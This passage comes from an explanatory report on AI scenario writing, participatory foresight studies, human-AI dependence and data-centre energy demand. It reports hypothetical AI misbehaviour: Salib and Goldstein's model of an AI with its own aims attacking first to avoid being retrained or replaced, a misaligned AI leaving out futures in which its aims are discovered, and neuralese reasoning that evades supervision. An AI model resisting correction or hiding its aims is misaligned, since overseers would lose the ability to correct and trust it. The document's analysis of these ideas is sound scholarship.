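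Writing the story can expose several kinds of weakness in policy proposals. A call for "democratic, multinational" AI may turn out to contain no concrete plan. Retraining helped displaced workers after earlier inventions, but it fails in a story where AI can also learn the new jobs. Making AI companies legally liable for harm may be sensible, but it wouldn't settle what OpenBrain should do when it has a suspicious AI and a Chinese rival two months behind.

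Writing a detailed storyline changed Plan A. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder, then realised that neither could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it. This is an advantage over a list of recommendations, where a treaty can come before the means of enforcing it without anyone noticing.

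### Publishing nearly everything

Plan A rests on total research transparency, one of its strangest proposals. AI companies would publish almost all their algorithms, code and training records, but keep the model weights secret because anyone who stole them could run the AI without supervision.

The first difficulty is publishing the research without leaking the model's weights. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* separates the data centres that serve customers, which stay private, from those that develop new models. It caps the information leaving each research site at about one megabyte a second, auctions that bandwidth, and publishes a copy of all outgoing data online. If a model's weights fill a terabyte, or a million megabytes, a thief would need the whole channel for about 12 days, and the traffic would be public. Hiding the weights in 1 per cent of the traffic would take more than three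 years. The cap therefore looks workable against a slow leak, but it would not stop a thief from carrying out a hard drive.

A government with a hidden data centre would use the published algorithms. The team estimates that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency. If researchers worked behind a security barrier and inspectors released only edited reports, 47 per cent would still leak, largely because people go home with ideas in their heads. Confining the researchers to the site would cut this to 14 per cent, but outsiders could no longer check whether the work was safe. The team calls these figures very rough and says its members are not security experts. It accepts the extra leaks from total transparency because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects, but someone who fears secret projects more should prefer the barrier.

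Companies in the deal would have less reason to race, since rivals could copy any new algorithm at once. For example, they would gain little from "neuralese", AI reasoning in a form that people cannot read, which might make a system more capable but harder to supervise. But a company might avoid testing its AI for bad behaviour if it had to publish every embarrassing result.

The deal might also collapse. Kokotajlo guesses that a hundred times as much computing power would make AI research about ten times faster, so a final sprint to superintelligence that would have taken a year might take five weeks. Plan A therefore gives each side a switch to destroy the other's new data centres. As a cruder safeguard, America could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. Both measures deliberately make each country depend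 on the other to leave its computers alone. But neither country could take back an algorithm that had been published to the whole world. A reader who commented on *AI 2040* at the Alignment Forum similarly argued that, with so much uncertainty, we should prefer policies we can amend later.

The story's largest gap is at the beginning. America's leading companies would have to give away their main advantage, and its government would have to share much of its lead with China. The transparency plan acknowledges that both would probably object. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee calls the idea "a very tall order" and expects a more limited system of outside auditors. Plan A's rule exempts America from following its incentives, so the story tests the policy against every important opponent except the one most able to block it.

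So transparency is a workable design, with some repairs, but the story gives little reason to expect anyone to adopt it. Almost nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China, which Kokotajlo now sees as a gap. He thinks strict domestic regulation would be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. He would also like governments to play out such plans against an opponent, which a lone author cannot do. By his account, in a war game before the Battle of Midway, a Japanese officer playing the Americans ambushed the Japanese fleet from the north, and his superiors dismissed the result.

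### What fifty pages leave out

A detailed story makes specific claims that critics can dispute. The team offered $100 for each error and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario, and one sceptic responded with *My AI Predictions for 2027*, which predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself by the end of that year. At least one side will have to concede something. But Lifland told AXRP he was disappointed by how few good alternatives people had written, given how many had read the original.

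Readers tend to remember very little of a long story. Lifland thinks the name AI 2027 led many of them to fix on the year. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* predicts that most people will never read the second scenario and will know it as a few sentences about slowing down and making a deal with China. (Kokotajlo also takes seriously the criticism that his team's stories reinforce the idea of a race.)

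The more serious drawback is that describing one future in detail leaves less room for others. In both stories, superintelligence arrives quickly unless somebody stops it. Neither story is much help to a minister deciding what to do in a world like Slow Burn, where AI progress stalls after 2028 and the public resists it. In the discussion under *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, the team's reply to a critic, one participant thought the central disagreement was whether such powerful AI is real at all. A reader who thinks it isn't can discard nearly the whole plan, including parts that might have been useful anyway. With a set of scenarios, that reader can reject one future and still use the others.

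The AI Futures Project recognises the danger of clinging to one story and recommends policies that would work in many others. It also thinks that even a one-page scenario is better than none. The British health department could write one page for each of the five government scenarios, describing month by month how well the rule that a doctor must sign off every AI decision works. These five pages would be far less vivid than AI 2027, but they would include the two slow futures that the department dropped from its own exercise.

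## Does it matter who writes the scenarios?

Officials would probably write those five pages themselves. They could also ask radiologists, patients or a chatbot to write them, and each would probably produce different stories. A radiologist knows how quickly a tired doctor starts agreeing with the software, and a patient might think first of the wait for a second opinion. A chatbot has no experience of working or waiting in a hospital, but it can produce a hundred versions in a morning.

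### Who took part in 59 studies

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed how computer scientists use scenarios to study emerging technologies. They searched ten years of papers in the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, screened 555 records and kept 59 papers. Twenty-one were mainly about AI, and all but one of those appeared in 2022 or later. The 59 papers had five main purposes:

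- finding out what the people affected by a technology need and value (22 papers)
- helping marginalised groups imagine their own technological futures (12)
- provoking ethical reflection (10)
- anticipating threats and risks (10)
- exploring how people see a new technology before its launch (5)

The reviewers also graded how much influence participants had:

| Level | What participants could do | Papers |
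|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing: the researchers wrote and judged the scenarios alone | 3 |
| Consult | Rate or comment on the scenarios | 21 |
| Include | Change options that the researchers had drafted | 13 |
| Collaborate | Help to create the work, without equal authority | 17 |
| Own | Design the work, with at least an equal say in the outcome | 5 |

Participants could shape the work in 35 papers. In another 21, researchers only consulted them, and experts alone had written the scenarios in 19 of these. The British government's public workshops would probably count as consultation too, since participants saw only finished scenarios. The review records who took part, but it doesn't test whether their involvement improved the scenarios.

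### 106 stories about chatbots

In one of the 59 papers, members of the public wrote the scenarios. For *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) recruited 135 people in the United States through Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for online research. Each wrote a short story about how personal chatbots would affect people and society, for better or worse, and then explained why those effects mattered. The task took about 45 minutes and paid $9.75, with $2 more for the best tenth of the stories.

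The researchers told participants not to use AI and disabled copying and pasting. They removed 15 stories that were off topic. A detection tool then flagged 16 others as probably machine-written, and 14 of those writers withdrew when the researchers contacted them, leaving 106 stories. As many as 12 per cent of the on-topic stories may have come from a chatbot, though detectors make mistakes and some honest writers may have withdrawn rather than argue.

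The writers were much more hopeful about themselves than about society:

| | Stories with benefits | Stories with harms |
|---|---|---|
| For individuals | 47 | 40 |
| For society | 5 | 26 |

Participants imagined chatbots that encouraged shy people, kept depressed people company, helped students learn faster and took over dull work. Many of the harms they imagined came from relying on a chatbot that worked well. It made a task easy, so the user stopped making an effort and lost the skill. One participant wrote that "the more we use AI, the more dumb we're all going to become". Some characters trusted a chatbot too much, did bad work and lost their jobs. For society as a whole, participants feared unemployment, misinformation and dependence on a few technology companies.

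If people expect chatbots to help them personally but harm everyone collectively, they will keep using chatbots and hope that somebody else deals with the harm. The region's hospitals are in the same position with their radiologists.

### What experts and the public missed

According to Kieslich and colleagues, earlier assessments of AI's impact dealt mostly with tangible, measurable risks. Some of the public's concerns were harder to measure. For example, several writers asked which activities ought to remain human. In one story, chatbots led people to abandon religion, and in another, the birth rate fell because users had become isolated. The researchers add that the EU's AI Act focuses on making the technology safer, whereas most of the writers worried about what people would do with it.

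This comparison is loose, because nobody gave experts the same task as the public and sorted their answers the same way. The two groups' themes also overlap, since lost jobs and fading skills appear in both the British government's scenarios and the public's stories.

The themes Kieslich and colleagues report in the public's scenarios include neither an arms race between states nor an AI that hides its aims, both of which are central to AI 2027. But the instructions asked about personal chatbots and showed a screenshot of ChatGPT, so the writers had little reason to bring up either.

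Members of the public were weaker at proposing remedies. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, took 31 measures that lay people had suggested against political manipulation by AI. A panel of the researchers, with expertise in policy, law, journalism and AI, estimated each measure's cost and ruled out nine as legally or technically impossible. One of the nine was legal action by the government against news organisations that spread fake news. Lay participants gave it 5.8 out of 7 for agreement, but the panel thought it would violate freedom of the press. A single expert's objection was enough to exclude a measure, and the experts agreed with one another only moderately, so some of the nine may be workable.

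### GPT-4 and fifty harms

*Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) was an early test of machine-written scenarios. It used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and started from a list of 50 ways generative AI might affect news and public information, grouped into ten themes. Members of the research group had compiled the list from stories by a varied set of human writers.

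The researchers first gave GPT-4 only the ten themes and asked for ten scenarios on each. The scenarios repeated the same few harms. Nine of the ten on well-being, for example, involved mental harm, and none involved physical harm. Only one theme had scenarios that covered everything on the human list.

GPT-4 did better when the prompt named a specific harm. The researchers asked it for three scenarios on each of the 50 harms, and two researchers checked whether each scenario depicted the right harm. If one of the three failed, they generated a replacement. They dropped 11 harms because more than one scenario failed. So people supplied the list of harms and selected the scenarios, but the article doesn't describe anyone rewriting the text.

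A panel of 234 people then rated the scenarios 3.94 out of 5 for plausibility on average. That is a respectable score, but the survey included no human-written scenarios, so it can't show whether GPT-4 wrote better or worse than people do.

GPT-4 also wrote a second version of each scenario, in which a law required disclosure of AI-generated content. Raters scored these versions 0.38 points less severe on average. In one original scenario, a reader called Mary cannot escape partisan news. In the second version, the law requires "AI-generated" labels, which lead her to question what she reads and look for articles by people with opposing views. Raters scored this version two points less severe.

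The law helps Mary only because GPT-4 wrote her as someone who reads labels and acts on them. The score measures how convincing raters found the improvement, which is weak evidence that labels would produce it. Entrants in the worldbuilding contest were also free to decide how their characters behaved.

By 2026 the group was using language models to rate scenarios as well as rewrite them. The 31 measures against manipulation can be combined in more than two billion ways, far too many for people to rate. On a test set of 18 scenarios, ratings by OpenAI's o3-mini were fairly close to people's, with correlations of 0.79 for severity and 0.62 for plausibility. However, in a larger set of 234 scenarios, individual raters had hardly agreed with one another (a reliability score of 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). A model that reproduces the average rating hides most of this disagreement, which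 policymakers often need to know about.

### Do the stories come out alike?

Scenarios are useful as a set only if they differ, and language models tend to repeat themselves. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories people had posted on a Reddit writing forum. The models' stories were consistently more alike. Telling a model what to avoid, or increasing the randomness of its word choices, made no meaningful difference.

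AI-written plots may also lean towards the status quo. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) examined stories by gpt-4o-mini, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken, and found that the plots were similar across many countries and emphasised stability. If newer models share this tendency, their scenarios will miss big shifts, as Wack said forecasts do.

More detailed prompts can make AI-written stories more varied. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), researchers gave a model detailed biographies of individual authors to write as. The average similarity between its stories fell from 0.68 to 0.58, and the AI texts were more varied within each genre than the human ones. GPT-4 similarly improved when it received 50 specific harms instead of ten themes. A health department could try this by asking for one story from the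 viewpoint of a radiologist on night shifts and another from that of a patient who can't afford a second reading. Much of the variety would then come from the person who chose the viewpoints.

These studies of variety all used fiction, so they are only indirect evidence about policy scenarios. They also compared machines working alone with people working alone, whereas a workshop might use both. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people using ChatGPT each had more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike because the model made similar suggestions to different people. Organisers could reduce this effect by collecting everyone's ideas before anyone opens a chatbot.

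### When an AI system writes about AI

If the department asks a chatbot how hospitals and AI will come to depend on each other, it will hardly get an independent opinion. The answer will be based on what people have already written about AI, from science fiction to advertising, and on further training by a company that sells AI.

This further training can leave gaps. GPT-4 produced no usable set of scenarios about discrimination, and the researchers suspected its safety training was the reason. It also failed on "machine autonomy", another item on the human list. A badly worded prompt could explain this second failure, but a department that relied on GPT-4 alone might have missed machine autonomy, the item on the list closest to the Take-Off scenario.

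Using a model as the judge adds another problem, because language models sometimes favour their own writing. Barnett and colleagues argue that such a bias would raise the scores of all policies and leave their ranking unchanged. They also tried two of Anthropic's Claude models as raters. These gave lower scores overall, but the improvement after each policy did not differ significantly from o3-mini's. This is some reassurance about o3-mini, but the comparison would not reveal an optimism about policy shared by all the models. They may well share one, because they learn from much of the same text. The problem could also worsen over time as machine-written stories posted online become training material for later models.

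A misaligned system would be an even worse author, because it might leave out futures in which people discover its aims. Even if no current system does this, a chatbot's story about AI accepting human oversight is not evidence that a future AI will accept it.

The department could test a model for bias by asking it for 50 stories about a hospital that depends on one software supplier and 50 about a hospital that depends on one drug manufacturer. People who didn't know the purpose of the test would then record how often the dependence ended badly and who got the blame. A large difference could have causes other than bias, since software and drugs fail in different ways, but the department would know where to suspect bias.

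### Fairness, range and accuracy

Many researchers say that wider participation produces better scenarios. Pérez-Ortiz writes in *From Prediction to Foresight* (2024) that involving marginalised groups reduces bias, and the 2025 review repeats an older claim that participation makes simulations of the future more realistic. Neither tests whether participation produces better scenarios, and "better" could mean fairer, wider-ranging in ideas or more accurate.

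Patients have a claim, on grounds of fairness, to help choose which futures the ministry plans for, because they will have to live with the hospital's software. That claim holds even if their ideas are ordinary and don't improve the scenarios. Whether a study satisfies it depends on how much influence the study gives them. Only five of the 59 papers in the review gave participants authority over the outcome. Paying people $9.75 for a story gives them no say in any decision, and Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that an online panel leaves out people with poor digital skills.

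There is some evidence that participation widens the range of ideas. The public's stories raised concerns that measurable lists of risks tend to omit, and human writers had named harms that GPT-4 missed when it had only broad themes to work from. But part of this gain may come from numbers. If one person in 106 would bring up religion, a panel of 16 drawn from the same population has only a 14 per cent chance of hearing about it:

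1 − (105/106)¹⁶ ≈ 0.14

The Hungarian panel may be narrow both because it is small and because its members are alike. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give the same task to equal numbers of experts and lay people, which none of these studies did.

Nobody has shown that participation makes scenarios more accurate. There is slightly more evidence that software does, though it comes from a program that works quite differently from a chatbot. In *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), an analyst writes down what each actor wants and can do. The program then finds every outcome that a chain of up to five events could reach, without ranking the outcomes by likelihood. Starting from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021, it produced eight scenarios. Across these scenarios, five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. Three wars broke out among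 the six countries over the next five years, and all three were between pairs the program had included. Five pairs chosen at random would include all three about 2 per cent of the time.

But random choice is a weak baseline. Anyone who followed the news in 2021 might have picked the same hostile pairs. The researchers also published their rules after the wars had begun. A second test, on shipping routes, included the blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

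Researchers could run a fairer test on stories that already exist. The instructions for the 106 chatbot stories asked for a setting in time, so some stories should contain claims that people can check when the date arrives. Researchers could collect similar claims from experts and language models before anyone knows the answers, then score all three sets of claims the same way.

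## What kinds of dependence between humans and AI have been imagined?

People who rely on a chatbot also rely on the company that runs it, but the company may not need any one of them. Writers on the future of AI have given four main answers to the question of who will need whom, and whether either side will have an alternative:

| Future | What people need from AI | What AI or its owners need from people | Could either side do without the other? |
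|---|---|---|---|
| AI remains a tool | Cheaper and faster work | Instructions, supervision and custom | People could return to older methods, at a cost |
| People and AI merge | Help with thinking, learning and choosing | Data, upkeep and a place in human life | Neither could leave without losing part of itself |
| People lose their influence | Income, services and protection | Less every year | AI can replace people, but people cannot replace AI |
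| People and AI strike bargains | Inventions such as vaccines | Computers and labour | Either could attack instead of trading |

### People as supervisors

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they separate AI methods, the applications built on them, and their adoption, and argue that each moves at its own speed. In slides based on the same work and with the same title, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Language models are the method and an AI code editor is the product. Some people already use such products to make simple apps, while software that adapts closely to each user would come later. He also points to a big gap between models and useful products.

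In one imagined future, people and organisations keep control of AI, and controlling it takes up a growing share of their work. Augmented Growth, one of the British government's scenarios for 2030, is similar in that people still review most of what AI produces. People would not have to outperform AI to stay necessary, because somebody would still have to decide what it should do and answer for the results. A firm that left its AI unsupervised could also face expensive mistakes.

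How long people keep supervising software depends partly on the cost of checking its decisions. Suppose an insurer uses software to decide claims and pays each claims handler £40,000 a year to check the decisions. A ten-minute check costs about £4 in wages, and a wrong decision costs £2,000. If the software gets one claim in 100 wrong, each unchecked claim loses the insurer £20 on average, so checking saves money. If it gets only one in 1,000 wrong, the expected loss is £2, and the insurer saves money by dropping the checks. Supervisors could therefore lose their jobs because the software works well, unless the law requires them or a rare mistake could ruin the company.

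Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that new and riskier uses of AI will keep appearing and will need supervisors. This is plausible for several decades if adoption is as slow as they expect, but slow adoption doesn't determine the eventual outcome. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but argues that this doesn't make AI a normal technology. The most worrying account of one-sided dependence also describes a gradual change.

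### From recommendations to a single organism

Some researchers expect people and AI to change each other so much that "tool" will no longer be the right word for AI. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) describes an early form of this in recommender systems, the software that suggests songs, products or routes. Someone picks from the suggestions, the system learns from the choice, and its new suggestions influence the person's next choice. People and technology have always shaped each other, but this loop is unusually fast because the software records every choice and can retrain with little human oversight.

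Two parties can influence each other even when only one depends on the other. A music service needs listeners in general, but it is hardly affected if one of them leaves. That listener may no longer be familiar with other ways of finding music.

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, the evolutionary biologists Rainey and Hochberg (2025) consider whether a much closer union is possible, in which humans and AI become so interdependent that they form a new kind of evolutionary individual. A press release from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, compares this to the ancient fusion of two microbes that produced complex cells. According to the institute's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, human-AI systems would have to do more than cooperate closely. They would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their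 organisation, so that natural selection could act on the combination.

A person with a phone doesn't meet these conditions, because the phone and its owner don't reproduce together. A family would come closer if it handed down an AI tutor that raised each generation of children and changed a little each time. Selection could then favour some pairings of family and tutor over others. If this happened only through births and deaths, it would take many generations.

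The best argument for merger is that it would remove much of the reason for conflict, because two partners that can survive only together gain nothing from destroying each other. But when the microbes fused, one partner became the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. Mitochondria have lost most of their original genes and can't live alone. Both partners' descendants flourished, but the mitochondria did so only as parts of a larger cell. People who hope to merge with AI would need some reason to expect that humans wouldn't end up in the mitochondria's position.

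Others hope for a close partnership in which people and AI remain separate. The Hungarian panel's "entangled AI" was one such vision. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes another, in which humans and AI align with each other. Some mutual adjustment seems desirable, because an AI that only had to obey fixed human wishes could not help people improve them.

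The danger is that people will do most of the adjusting. If an AI system can influence what its users want, it can reach agreement by changing their wants, and they will then sincerely say they are satisfied. This would be a form of Emerson's "cost reduction", caused by the stronger party. Researchers could test for this by recording what people want before they start using a system, then comparing them some years later with similar people who never used it.

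### Losing influence without a fight

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control even if no AI system plotted against them. They start from the fact that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. These systems also need people to run, which creates an incentive to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. This second reason is easy to miss because every society so far has depended on people.

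In the economy, the process could go like this:

1. Firms give AI first tasks and then decisions, because rivals that do so are faster and cheaper. Employers of people also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions, while AI has few equivalent costs.
2. Workers and employers stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes it harder to manage without AI.
3. Pay for labour, which has stayed at around 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, falls as a share of the economy. Households lose the income behind consumer spending, now about 70 per cent of GDP.
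4. Companies follow the money and produce less for households and more for AI systems and whoever controls them.

People could lose their say over what the economy produces even as investments or government payments make them richer than they are today. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI operations outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities, even though the economy looks rich.

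Culture has depended on people too, because an idea could spread only if someone repeated it. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI can now write, choose and pass on ideas, so a harmful one might spread without many human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, the posts became training material, and a few lines of prompting could then make later models from other companies adopt the same personality. Sydney did little harm, as they acknowledge, and people did most of the posting, so the case is weak evidence for a culture that runs without people.

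Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need has pushed even authoritarian governments to educate their people, and that in South Korea and Taiwan this investment helped bring democracy after two generations. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and can become less responsive to them. A government could similarly fund itself by taxing AI companies, police its streets with machines and use software to draft its laws. Elections might continue, but the government would have less to lose by ignoring voters.

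The systems cannot be relied on to correct one another. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would solve the economic problem but make the political one worse, because citizens would need the state for their living while the state no longer needed their work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

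Their argument requires AI to become a better substitute for people in almost every role, but it does not require AI to be misaligned. Each system could do exactly what its user asked, and each user could have a sensible reason for asking. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled while people still had to do a tenth of most jobs, the economy might continue to need them.

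### Trading with an AI that wants something else

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, begin with AI systems that have their own aims, can plan, and are powerful enough to be dangerous but not to win a conflict easily. The law treats such a system as property. If its aims overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent, the owner will want to replace it with one whose aims overlap by 80 per cent. The system can expect this, so it has a reason to attack first.

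Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with illustrative payoffs. For people, "attack" includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise of peace would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after one side had won. Nor would a law against shutting AI systems down, since people could repeal it later.

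Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue over harm done to them. An AI could design a vaccine in exchange for some time on people's computers. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce and leaves both sides better off. In their model, a trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have earned more than the 5,000 they could have seized by attacking. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so the law could punish it for fraud or violence.

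This model leaves out impatience. Suppose that each side values every trade slightly less than the one before, by a fraction d. Trading forever is then worth:

3 + 3(1 − d) + 3(1 − d)² + … = 3 / d

This exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.0006, or 0.06 per cent per trade. With one trade a day, the value of future trades can fall by about 20 per cent a year, which is a fairly easy condition to meet. With one trade a month, it can fall by less than 1 per cent a year, and few investors discount the future so little. If d is too high, no number of trades is enough, although Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean more trades before cooperation wins. d can also represent the risk that the trading will stop. If each side sees a 0.1 per cent chance per trade that the other will break off, trading is worth only 3,000. The numbers are only illustrative, and larger gains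 from each trade would allow a higher d, but the argument holds only if both sides expect a long future together.

Salib and Goldstein also note that cooperation emerges only if the number of trades has no fixed limit. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would plan to attack then, which would give the other a reason to attack one trade earlier, and so on back to the present. An AI that expected to have no use for people after 2045 would therefore have a reason to attack in 2040.

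Even with contracts, the two sides in the model could still attack each other, because neither wants to be the only peaceful one. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would signal that people intend to cooperate. They would deny AI systems the rights to privacy, to copy themselves and to improve themselves, any of which could quickly upset the balance.

They also cite evidence that trade between people promotes peace. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. But this is weak evidence about AI, because those traders could not copy themselves or quickly learn each other's jobs.

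Peace could also come on terms that are bad for people. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20 per cent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40 per cent from fighting (half of the remaining 80), so both should accept a settlement that gives them more. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, it can expect 72 per cent from fighting and people can expect 8. Both still prefer a settlement, but people's share could be anywhere between 8 and 28 per cent. The destruction war would cause gives the AI a reason to keep the peace, but it doesn't make the relation more equal.

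### Would a better worker still hire people?

The bargains must continue even after AI becomes better than people at every task. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage for this. A lawyer who can earn $1,000 an hour will pay an accountant $300 to do her taxes, even if she could do them herself in half an hour, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI might likewise hire people to maintain its servers if it had better uses for its computing time.

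The same reasoning implies a limit on what the AI would pay. Suppose an hour on a chip is worth £100 to the AI, and controlling a robot for one repair takes six minutes of chip time. Leaving aside the cost of the robot, the AI will pay a person up to £10 for the repair. If it learns to do the repair with six seconds of chip time, its limit falls to 17p. Even if an hour on a chip is by then worth £1,000, the limit is £1.67. Salib and Goldstein expect more capable AI to gain more from hiring people, because its time will be more valuable. This is true only if AI improves faster at its most valuable work than at the tasks it would hire people to do.

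Comparative advantage gives people some work but doesn't guarantee a wage they can live on. Salib and Goldstein recognise one version of this problem. If an AI is short of chips, it can feed people without using any up, but if it is short of energy, every worker uses some of what it needs, and it would do better to seize the power supply.

People's other asset is the computers they own. But an AI that has bought computers needs the sellers less, and Salib and Goldstein accept that trade in resources prevents conflict only until the resources have been transferred. People could rent out computers instead of selling them, so that the AI would have to keep trading with the owners.

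### The insurer and its claims handlers

The insurer example shows how quickly mutual dependence can become one-sided. Suppose the insurer earns £10 million a year in fees (about £830,000 a month), and customers pay only for claims it settles. Without software, a month's strike by all 100 handlers costs it £830,000 in fees but saves £330,000 in wages, a net loss of £500,000. The handlers lose those wages, so both sides have a reason to reach a deal.

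Software then takes over nine-tenths of the work on every claim, and the insurer keeps ten handlers to do the rest. Later the software takes over the last tenth. The insurer pays for the software whether or not anyone is on strike.

| Who does the work | Handlers | Loss from a month's strike | Loss from a month without the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | £500,000 | None |
| Software does nine-tenths of each claim | 10 | £800,000 | £750,000 |
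| Software does everything | 0 | None | £830,000 |

The ten remaining handlers can cause more damage than 100 could before, because no claim goes out without them. They may get a large pay rise, although 90 former colleagues could take their jobs. This fits a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which wages rise as automation advances and then collapse shortly before it is complete. A union that looked only at wages might therefore overestimate how secure its members' jobs are.

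The handlers' power also depends on how the work is designed. If the software settled nine-tenths of the claims by itself and left the difficult ones to the ten handlers, a strike would cost the insurer only about £50,000. The handlers would have a sixteenth of the power, even though their number and their jobs hadn't changed.

Mutual dependence is unstable here because it gives the insurer a reason to end it. The more the ten handlers can demand, the more the insurer will pay for software to replace them. It may have to, since a rival without handlers could charge less. The handlers can't replace the software in the same way, and after a few years without practice they might not manage even their tenth of the old workload. The dependence lasts only while there is a step that software can't do, and the handlers don't control how long that is.

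Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the loss of human influence through measures such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes. The insurer suggests another measure, in which a government estimates every few years what a month's strike and a month without AI would each cost every industry. A sharp rise in both figures would be an early warning, because the cost of a strike falls only when AI has almost completely replaced the workers.

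### Shares, laws, votes and power stations

People could keep some power even after employers stopped needing their labour. Nobody has measured how long each source of power would last, so any estimate is rough.

Ownership is the most direct answer. Suppose the 100 handlers owned the insurer in equal shares and the software cost £1 million a year. Automation would save £4 million in wages and add £3 million to profits. Each handler would lose a £40,000 salary but receive an extra £30,000 a year without working. But most workers own little of the company that employs them, and those who lose their jobs may have to sell their shares within a few years. Where courts protect property, shares could last for generations. Owners would probably lose control of the company sooner, because those who let AI make the decisions may earn more than those who insist on understanding them.

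A law could require a person to approve every claim, which would keep the insurer in the middle row of the table. But a parliament can repeal such a law within one term, and companies that would save money have a reason to lobby for repeal. The law can also become a formality while still in force, as the sign-off rule for doctors did in the Take-Off scenario. Such laws are therefore likely to erode within years unless a group with its own power defends them.

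The power of the vote should last longer. Retired people pay less tax on average and don't serve in armies, yet they keep their votes and often benefit from election results. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in the late 1960s and has remained one despite its large oil revenue. This suggests that established institutions can survive for half a century when a government has another source of income. Norway is only a partial test, because it still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and staff the state. If machines took over the police and army, enforcing an election result would depend on whoever controlled the machines. Voting could then lose its power within a few years, even if elections continued.

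People may also continue to prefer humans for some work, such as nursing or leading a congregation. This demand could provide many jobs, and Salib and Goldstein expect people to hire one another if AI has more valuable things to do. But the customers still need an income. A village whose residents all worked cutting one another's hair would have full employment but no influence over the AI companies that supply its medicine. The preference for people could also fade in about a generation, since children who grow up with AI tutors and companions may not share it.

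AI depends on power stations, chip factories and mines that people run. This dependence is physical, so no law or court ruling can end it. It would end when robots could build and repair the whole supply chain, including the robots themselves. In *AI 2027* this takes about two years from 2028, with superintelligence directing the work. It would take decades if factories adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Without superintelligence, decades seems more likely, because the supply chain depends on people as long as they have to do even one essential step.

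But this reliance gives power mainly to the people who run the power stations and factories. Hairdressers can't turn off a data centre by going on strike, and the engineers who can turn it off work for companies that earn money by keeping it on. Those engineers would also hesitate if hospitals and water systems depended on the same AI. Governments could keep the threat of switching AI off credible by paying for crews who can run essential services without it, much like the region's spare radiologists.

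## How do AI scenarios deal with energy, climate and nature?

The power stations that keep AI running also supply homes and hospitals. If electricity, water or land runs short, people and AI compete for it, and the emissions from producing more electricity affect everyone. Energy analysts study this competition with numerical models that include little social change. Designers and ecologists have developed scenario methods that start from nature, but these describe futures with few numbers.

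### Four cases for data centres

In April 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published *Energy and AI*. *Energy demand from AI*, the report's section on electricity use, estimates that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of all electricity. One terawatt-hour would supply roughly 370,000 British homes for a year.

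The agency's model starts from the number of servers that the industry expects to ship, since servers use about 60 per cent of a data centre's electricity. Its analysts then vary how quickly AI spreads, how efficient it becomes and how many bottlenecks slow construction:

| Case | What happens | TWh in 2030 | TWh in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | AI spreads faster, and chip makers and power grids keep up | About 1,250 | Over 1,700 |
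| Base | AI spreads quickly, within the limits of supply | 945 | About 1,200 |
| High Efficiency | People use as much AI as in the Base Case, but software, chips and buildings waste less energy | Below 945 | About 970 |
| Headwinds | AI spreads slowly, and local bottlenecks delay construction | About 700 | About 700 |

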